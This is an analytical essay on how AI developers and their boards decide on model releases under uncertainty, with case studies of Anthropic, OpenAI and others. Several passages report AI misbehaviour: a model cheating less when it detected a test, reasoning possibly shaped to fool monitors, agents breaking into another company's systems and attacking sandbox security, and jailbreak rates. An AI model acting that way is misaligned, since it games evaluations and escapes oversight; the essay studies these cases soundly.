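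Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them, and the Trust is only consulted. The board could therefore remove the Trust's power to approve Risk Reports even if the Trust objected, though the trustees could respond by replacing directors. Some changes have strengthened oversight, such as the Trust's new right to request reviews, but others have narrowed it. Since July, for example, the company has had to show the complete report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

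The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the points where someone can veto a major advance to be among the most important commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But he concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy ultimately depends on trust in the company, because Anthropic can change the text at any time.

### OpenAI's advisers, executives and board

OpenAI describes its rules in two documents. It wrote the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to meet Californian and European legal requirements. If a model's residual risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't release it until further safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This justification draws on recommendations from the Safety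 Advisory Group, an internal panel.

The framework does not name the person who accepts the risk, but refers to an appendix of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 edition, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leaders may also decide without the group, so it cannot stop a release by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

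The chief executive can therefore overrule the advisers, and the board can overrule the chief executive. The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business under the control of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee, which is part of the Foundation's board, can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

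OpenAI's committee has to act to stop a release, whereas at Anthropic a release that depends on marginal risk needs the board's approval. If the directors are busy, divided or unsure, a release at OpenAI goes ahead unless enough of them are willing to confront the chief executive, while Anthropic's executives have to persuade the board first. However, OpenAI's arrangement covers more releases.

OpenAI's executives have to follow a cautious rule about missing evidence. The company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This limits what a chief executive can do with an ambiguous result. The executives still have to make the most difficult judgement, which is whether the safeguards required at that threshold are good enough.

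In the European Union, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models there, also oversee these risks. The framework does not specify whether they could keep a model out of the EU after the American executives had approved it. A parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, so refusing would take unusual determination. OpenAI presents major changes to the framework for oversight by the Irish board and the Foundation's committee, but neither has an explicit right to approve them.

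### Committees and executives at other developers

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, gives the decision to a committee. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level can become generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds its safety case adequate. The framework lists three councils that may review the plans for such a model, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) A committee can combine different kinds of knowledge, but outsiders can't tell from this rule which council made the final decision on a particular model, or who would have to explain a mistake.

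Microsoft and Meta assign the decision to executives without specifying their titles. Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving the test results and a recommendation, which must argue that the benefits outweigh the residual risk. Because delegates may sign, readers can't tell from the policy how senior the person who approved a given release was. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Amazon's senior leaders make a similar choice.

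| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Internal experts | Internal teams, sometimes with outside experts | Internal teams |
| Who recommends | The experts who draft the report, with comments from other staff | The Safety Advisory Group | The teams that write the safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | A corporate governance body |
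| Who else can block | The board and the Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | Senior management, though the framework sets out no appeal |
| Who is told | The board, the Trust and at least 200 staff; the public sees an edited report | The board's committee, which can demand information; the public sees a report on the model | Government authorities, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public |
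| Does internal use need approval? | Yes, under the officer's general duty to approve deployments | Yes, for some highly capable systems | A safety case for large-scale use of models that can greatly speed up AI research |

### Approving use inside the company

Using a model only inside the company is also a release, but fewer rules apply to it. A model that helps to write its successor's code could interfere with the successor's training or safety tests. Under Anthropic's policy, if the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also explain in the next Risk Report how it decided to start using such models. The company can do both after staff have begun to use the model.

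Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process that takes place before internal deployment. Review at that point is valuable because the model cannot yet read the company's code or run its experiments. The report also disclosed Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic has no plans to sell. If only public releases needed approval, nobody would have to sign off on such a model.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic for publishing a separate framework for legal compliance that has no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms at length, partly by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety. Such sacrifices are good evidence of what the present leaders care about, but a binding rule would also apply to their successors.

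Internal use can also extend beyond employees. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's contractors exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while the filters against bioweapons were off. Whoever approves internal use should therefore know how many people will have access, whether they are all employees, and which safeguards will be switched off for them.

### Who can remove the people who decide

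A chief executive who holds release authority is accountable only if someone else can take it away. At Anthropic this depends on an unusual share structure, which the company described when it applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* lists five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
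| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A vote on limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | No general vote |
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The Trust and the founders get no income from their special shares, although the founders also own ordinary shares.

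The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. If its trustees believed that Amodei had approved a dangerous release, they would have to persuade the Trust-elected directors to act, or replace them with people who would. This would take time, so the Trust's power is better suited to changing the leadership after a pattern of bad decisions than to stopping an imminent release.

Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If they decide by simple majority, four of them can control most general shareholder votes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he describes as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, according to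 Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

Family and professional ties may also affect how closely the board checks the chief executive. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, is the company's president and chairs the board. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors, which the stock exchange's rules allow because the Trust controls the board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has experience of needing outside approval, because Novartis cannot sell a medicine until a regulator approves it.

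The policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the chief executive has that power, the officer's independence depends on the other person who must sign the decision. A Qualified Person in a drug factory can also lose their job for refusing to sign, but the factory still needs a Qualified Person's certificate before it can sell the batch. A chief executive who replaced a stubborn safety officer with a more agreeable one would face no such obstacle.

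At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove him or elect a board that would.

Formal authority may also fail when someone tries to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the share filing, cites OpenAI as a warning against assuming that the real power structure of an AI company matches its documents. It adds that a trust agreement could easily leave trustees powerless in practice, even if nobody intended it.

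The Altman case doesn't show that boards are useless, because the directors gave staff and investors little explanation for removing him. A board that delayed one release until a particular test was finished, and said why, would have asked everyone to accept a much smaller disruption. But a board that can stop a release only by removing a popular founder has a poor substitute for the power to delay it.

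### What independent scores can tell

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that quoted Amazon's policy, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. The decision-making criteria include whether each major risk has a named owner, whether managers have a risk committee, and whether the company has set out how it makes go/no-go decisions. The oversight criteria include whether a board committee supervises decisions about risk.

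The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%, so the problem extends beyond a few careless firms. The study also found that companies generally failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate or to state the level of capability at which they would pause development. Both gaps give more power to whoever signs off a release, because no one can show that a chief executive exceeded a limit the company never stated.

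These scores measure companies' written policies, so a firm could score well while ignoring its own rules, and a cautious firm could score badly because it wrote little down. The study also predates Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 and OpenAI's framework of May 2026, so its scores for those two companies are out of date. Williams and Freund criticize the newer Anthropic policy for letting the company set its own goals, judge its own progress and choose what to redact. They still welcome the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer explained its decisions in such a structured way.

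### The case for leaving the decision to executives

The companies' best argument for executive control is that AI development moves too fast for a slower process. In 2024, Anthropic stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. That is a good reason not to make directors choose the tests, but a much weaker reason not to make them approve the result. Risk Reports appear every three to six months, so a week of board review for each one would take up 4% to 8% of the time between reports.

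A week's delay can still hurt a company when competitors are close behind, but the executives accept longer delays when they consider them worthwhile. In November 2026 Amodei postponed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He called this delay substantial in an industry whose leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the company can choose to wait six weeks, it can probably wait one week for a second opinion on its most dangerous models.

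Executives also know more than directors about the model, the tests and the people who ran them. But the engineers know more than the chief executive, who reads a report that others wrote, so an argument based only on knowledge would give the decision to the engineers. The chief executive adds a view of the whole company, including its finances and competitors, but this is the knowledge most likely to make a release look attractive. The directors can read the same report and the same internal objections. METR's doubts about the research threshold also suggest that well-informed outsiders can notice something that the company understated in its own assessment.

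The third argument is that one person should be clearly accountable. Earlier cases support this, because the firms that shared responsibility for the Nimrod's safety case could each hold another responsible. A single named executive is easier to question than three councils at Google DeepMind or the unnamed delegates at Microsoft. But accountability also requires someone who can judge the decision and impose a consequence. A chief executive who outranks the safety staff, helps to write the policy and can outlast a hostile board is prominent but not very accountable. Dismissing someone afterwards also would not remedy the largest harms that these policies address.

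Executive control works best for stopping a release. A chief executive can cancel a launch in minutes, while a board might take days to meet. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. None of the three arguments is a reason to let the same person approve a release alone. A company could let its chief executive or safety officer stop any release, and require board approval only for models that have crossed a capability threshold or that the company cannot show to be below one. Most releases would then go ahead as quickly as they do now.

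Mathur reports that Amodei has proposed a law under which regulators could block both commercial releases and internal use if they considered the risks unacceptable. In proposing it, Amodei has accepted that a chief executive's own judgement may not be enough. But until such a law applies to every competitor, he would bear the commercial cost of refusing a release while his rivals went ahead.

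## How AI developers have decided when tests left the risk open

In 2025 and 2026, the people who approve releases at Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly had to make that decision without knowing whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. They had plenty of test results, but the results were often consistent with either possibility.

### Why AI tests often settle little

If a model fails a task, testers learn only that it failed with the instructions, software and number of attempts they gave it. Someone else may get the same model to succeed by giving it better software, or by running it a thousand times and keeping the best answer. A test therefore shows the minimum a model can do. Skilled testers can uncover more of its abilities, but they cannot know how much they have missed.

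Very capable models pose a different problem because they pass nearly every test. METR rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human programmer. It estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so too few remained to show where its ability ended. OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

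Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer use them to argue that the risk was low. But passing a written test doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through real laboratory work. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

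A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. After this training, the model cheated more often on a set of programming tasks called ImpossibleCode. When the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less and often reasoned that the test called for honesty. The same instructions hardly affected the version without this training. The experiment shows how a model could look honest in a test and cheat elsewhere, but not that Anthropic's commercial models do so, because Anthropic deliberately trained this one to seek high scores.

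If a model behaves well in 3,000 trials, testers can normally use the rule of three from the earlier section to conclude that it misbehaves at most about 0.1% of the time. But if it recognised 90% of the trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 count, and the limit rises to 1%, even though the testers don't know which 300 those are.

When tests leave the risk open, developers can look for clues in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. But a model rewarded for its written reasoning can learn to write reasoning that scores well. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's admission that a series of errors had exposed this reasoning during training. The errors affected an estimated 5.1% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic believes they made the model's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

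Another weakness of safeguard tests is that attackers adapt. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on the 59% refused by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who fails can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would get through at least once 59% of the time. Filters outside the model and account bans should make this harder, but real attackers learn from each refusal and share what works. According to Mowshowitz, the UK government's AI Security Institute seems to have been much better at finding new jailbreaks for Claude than Anthropic's own methods were. The institute may still have missed some.

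### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one trial before the release, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. The trial could not show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that, according to Anthropic's modelling, someone might be able to synthesise a virus like the one that causes COVID.

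Anthropic's policy at the time used AI Safety Levels, which set stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company had not established that Opus 4 needed level 3, but for the first time it could not rule this out. Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer, and Amodei shared the decision and applied level 3 as a precaution. Level 3 included filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights.

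This was the "hold until shown safe" rule, but Anthropic applied it only to releasing the model without the stronger safeguards, and still sold the model with them. Such a precaution is fairly easy to accept because it uses some computing power and annoys some biologists but doesn't stop the company from selling the product. Anthropic later wrote that it had introduced level 3 at reasonable cost, and that it had built better filters because of the policy than it otherwise would have.

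The precaution determined which safeguards the model needed but could not guarantee that they would work. The Next Web reported an eleven-month gap in the filters on contractors' messages, and this gap began in the same month as the decision. The messages carried an internal-use label and involved roughly 50,000 people, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic mainly worried that there might be other mistakes of the same kind.

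Two months after Anthropic, OpenAI also released a system with stronger safeguards while the evidence about its risk was incomplete. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI had set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it released ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High anyway and switched on the safeguards for that level. OpenAI's leaders made the decision, with advice from its internal Safety Advisory Group.

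### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 people

By February 2026 Anthropic faced a threshold that was harder to test. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. Such a model could speed up the development of its successors, perhaps faster than anyone could check them. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests for this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had done so.

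Sixteen employees is a small sample, even if the question is a good one. If 17% of the staff had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would have had a 5% chance of including none of them. The employees could also all be wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

Anthropic supplemented this judgement with a Sabotage Risk Report on whether Opus 4.6 might secretly undermine the company's work, much as it would have had to do for a model above the threshold. It did so because it had expected models beyond Opus 4.5 to come close to the threshold, an expectation reported in SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). The Sabotage Risk Report rated the risk low but not negligible. It also disclosed that the model had knowingly given small amounts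 of help towards chemical weapons in some tests where it operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

The timing was less cautious. Anthropic had planned to publish the analysis shortly after the launch, and did so on 11 February, six days after releasing the model. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and published its review on 12 March, when customers had been using Opus 4.6 for five weeks. If an outside reader had found a serious flaw in the argument, it would have been too late to affect the decision to release this model, though it could have helped with the next one.

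Anthropic's first full Risk Report, also published in February, rated the danger from automated research as "very low". In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR thought the report's survey provided little evidence because of its size, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them. METR's more fundamental objection was that AI could accelerate research substantially long before it replaced any researcher completely, so a survey about replacement would miss the danger.

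### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to holding back a model, and pausing training if necessary, until it had the safeguards the model's abilities required. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a roadmap of safety goals, which the company calls nonbinding but will publicly grade itself on.

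In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its policy. First, its models had approached thresholds without clearly crossing them, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels. For example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that says the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights is "currently not possible". The rewritten policy also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its place at the front of safety research.

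The reasons differ in strength. Ambiguous test results justify caution as much as flexibility, and Anthropic had cited them as a reason for caution with Opus 4. The third reason is awkward for the company because a promise to pause matters most when the safeguards don't exist. Anthropic anticipated this objection, saying it could have kept the old wording by defining the higher safeguards weakly enough to meet easily, but preferred to be open about the problem. That is more honest, but it doesn't help customers and rivals who had relied on the original promise.

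The argument about competitors is the best of them, but it works only for a company that others can quickly match. *H*, the harm from releasing an unsafe model, is smaller if somebody else will release an equally dangerous one next month. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic probably had the most capable models in the world by August 2026. A leader that slows down can also slow the field a little.

Critics had complained about earlier changes too. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. When it released Opus 4 under level 3, Obsolete pointed out that it had published only broad thresholds for level 4, not the detailed warning tests it had originally promised. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The Obsolete journalist asked what a commitment means if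 a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny.

Mowshowitz argues more generally that a company should honour a threshold even when it believes that a particular crossing "should not count". People in a hurry to release a system will find reasons to discount a crossing, and a commitment is meant to guard against this. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since otherwise they would write only lax ones. But he wants changes to be much harder to make, especially when a decision is pending. I find this persuasive, and Anthropic's record supports it, because the company gave up the promise while it was already struggling to rule out a crossing of its research threshold.

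### Holding back Mythos Preview and Astra

Six weeks later, Anthropic decided not to sell its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, although no promise required it to hold the model back. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and no test could establish how much damage criminals would do with it before the software's owners repaired those flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic therefore gave access only to selected organisations that could use the model for defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

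Anthropic's executives relied largely on their own judgement when deciding on the release of Mythos Preview. hugobowne's *Section 2* summarises the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and safeguards). According to this summary, Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under its rewritten policy, which puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall view of the risk. The company's main risk categories are misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and Mowshowitz finds it odd that the list leaves out cyberattacks. The executives applied the "hold until shown safe" rule more strictly than they had with Opus 4, because this time the public had to wait for the model itself.

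A few contractors got around the restriction by obtaining an access key, and they held unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

OpenAI reached a comparable decision by following a rule. On 6 August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's framework classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The framework required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI says it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements and began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent.

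The missing evidence came within a month, when Astra, in tests led by experts, found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. It also judged the new safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. The precaution had been right in this case, whereas it remained unclear whether Opus 4 needed level 3.

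OpenAI had also become more cautious after an accident earlier that summer, when its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to secure its systems, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It then used the hardest tasks from the same test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the trials, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although OpenAI had paid particular attention to this fault when training Astra, and a model can also behave well because it suspects it is being tested.

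### The dispute over AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covered the period up to 15 July. The company said it had raised its estimate of misalignment risk because of recent cybersecurity incidents. It also concluded, with less confidence than before, that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, which was now the early-warning threshold. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company explained that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

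One newer test, CoBench, still distinguished between models. It measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2, which staff used heavily, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. On a broader index of ability, Model 2 was only about a month ahead of its predecessor, so the two measures suggested quite different rates of progress.

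Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before letting staff use it, starting with the parts of the company that had better controls. But the review was much shorter than usual and consisted mostly of discussions among the people most involved. The evidence came mainly from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but questions its size, since internal use may be the most dangerous kind.

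METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. It then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also reviewed the public and private versions of the August report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

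The measured speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Both ranges include the threshold of 2, so nobody could tell from the statistics alone whether Anthropic had crossed it. The answer also depended on which models people counted. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a model Anthropic had already released, gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models only the company had seen. Anthropic had trained three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

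METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If that is right, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which would fall short of a doubling threshold that counted only AI's contribution. Anthropic's policy is less demanding because it requires only that automation be a plausible cause of the doubling.

In informal polls, employees gave far higher figures, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company would not move 12 times as fast. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster, the project still takes 54% as long as before, a speed-up of less than 2. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more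 productive* gives similar reasons for doubting that a fourfold figure reported for Mythos Preview meant what it appeared to mean.

METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers also cannot examine most of the reasoning. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted about 100 pages and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this makes the findings harder to check. He said the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to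 go faster, and added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the findings that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR's report, the company told investors it had met the threshold. Its official answer had changed from no to yes between August and November. Some of the change reflects new models. But METR's criticism of the August report concerns acceleration that was already under way, so part of the change probably reflects how Anthropic treated uncertain results, which it counted as "not yet" in August and "close enough" in November.

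The new answer had a smaller effect than it would have had a year before. Anthropic's policy lists four measures that the company plans to complete by the time its models reach this threshold:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- complete records of critical AI development, with AI searching them for problems
- systematic assessments of whether its models are aligned
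- internal attacks on its safeguards that find more jailbreaks than its public reward programme does

In Mowshowitz's reading, the company reported some progress on these in August but was not close to finishing all of them. Unfinished safeguards at a threshold would have been a reason to stop under the old commitment, but they count as overdue plans under the new policy.

### The November delay and pause

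On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could catch up, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

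Anthropic needed time to meet the higher standard of security and alignment it now wanted before training. Amodei said that no incident or credible warning of one had prompted the delay. Mathur reported that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and training its most sensitive models in highly restricted computing clusters. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The repairs are reassuring, but they also mean that Anthropic had trained its earlier models on systems with thousands of undiscovered faults.

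No test could directly show whether the safeguards would be adequate for a model that did not yet exist, so Amodei had to choose a default, which was to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He argues instead for slowing development enough to steer it safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible.

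The delay came only eleven days after Anthropic's shares started trading, and Amodei called the postponed launches costly. It is less certain how much the delay improved safety. At the pace METR measured, about as much progress happens in six weeks as happened in three months during the earlier period, so the extra time is significant if the staff use it on the right problems. But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its competitors had not promised to wait.

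### Did a rule decide, or did the people in charge?

| Decision | What nobody knew | Who decided | Default | Rule or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Whether a novice could make a weapon with its help | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Assume danger and add safeguards | Rule |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | The same | OpenAI's leaders, with internal advice | Assume danger and add safeguards | Rule |
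| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Whether it could replace junior researchers | The same two people at Anthropic | Assume it could not, but write the extra analysis | Judgement about whether the rule applied |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | How much harm wide access would cause | Anthropic's executives | Withhold from the public | Judgement |
| Astra, August 2026 | Whether its cyber abilities were Critical | OpenAI's leaders, with internal advice | Assume danger and restrict work on it | Rule |
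| August 2026 Risk Report | Whether AI had doubled the pace of research | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Assume it had not | Judgement about whether the rule applied |
| Training delay and release pause, November 2026 | Whether safeguards would be adequate for the next model | Amodei and other leaders at Anthropic | Wait | Judgement |

The companies followed rules most faithfully when they already knew which safeguards to add and could afford them. Astra is the best evidence that a rule can also constrain a company in harder cases, because OpenAI's framework applied before the company had proof of the risk and interrupted work on an important model. Even so, under a rule of the form "if you cannot rule it out, add safeguards", leaders still decide whether the tests have ruled out the risk and whether the safeguards are good enough.

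Defenders of discretion can point out that Anthropic took its two most costly precautions, with Mythos Preview and in November, when no rule clearly required them. A rulebook written in 2023 would not have covered the first, because the company had not made cyberattacks one of its main risk categories. People who watch a model closely can respond to a danger that nobody listed in advance. Mowshowitz, who has little faith in the written thresholds, thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release and when.

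But the same discretion allowed Anthropic to rate a risk "very low" on evidence that METR found inadequate, and to report in August that research had not yet accelerated past the threshold. Outsiders learned about the weak points months later, and only because the company let METR review the evidence. They also cannot count on a precaution that depends on who runs the company and how well it is doing. Under the same policy, a different chief executive facing a more aggressive competitor could have started training in November.

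Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's recent steps over time. The January start would be a good place to begin. The company could publish the security and alignment results it needs before training and name someone other than the head of the training team to confirm them.

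## What governments and outside reviewers can decide about an AI release

Anthropic's leaders chose to wait in November 2026, and no American law would have made them. Yet in June the US government had taken the company's best models off the market in a single evening. Governments and outside reviewers can have four different powers over a release:

- To be told: the developer must hand over its own account of a model's risks.
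- To examine: outsiders can test the model or read the company's internal evidence.
- To delay: outsiders can hold a release back for a limited time, after which it goes ahead unless they take a further step.
- To forbid: the release cannot go ahead until the outsiders agree or someone overrules them.

A regulator that cannot examine a model has to rely on the developer's claims about it. If a regulator can forbid a release without examining the model, it may base that decision on a rumour.

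### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

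A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define in advance how much risk it will accept. It may then develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The company therefore still decides whether to release a model, and it also writes the standard for that decision.

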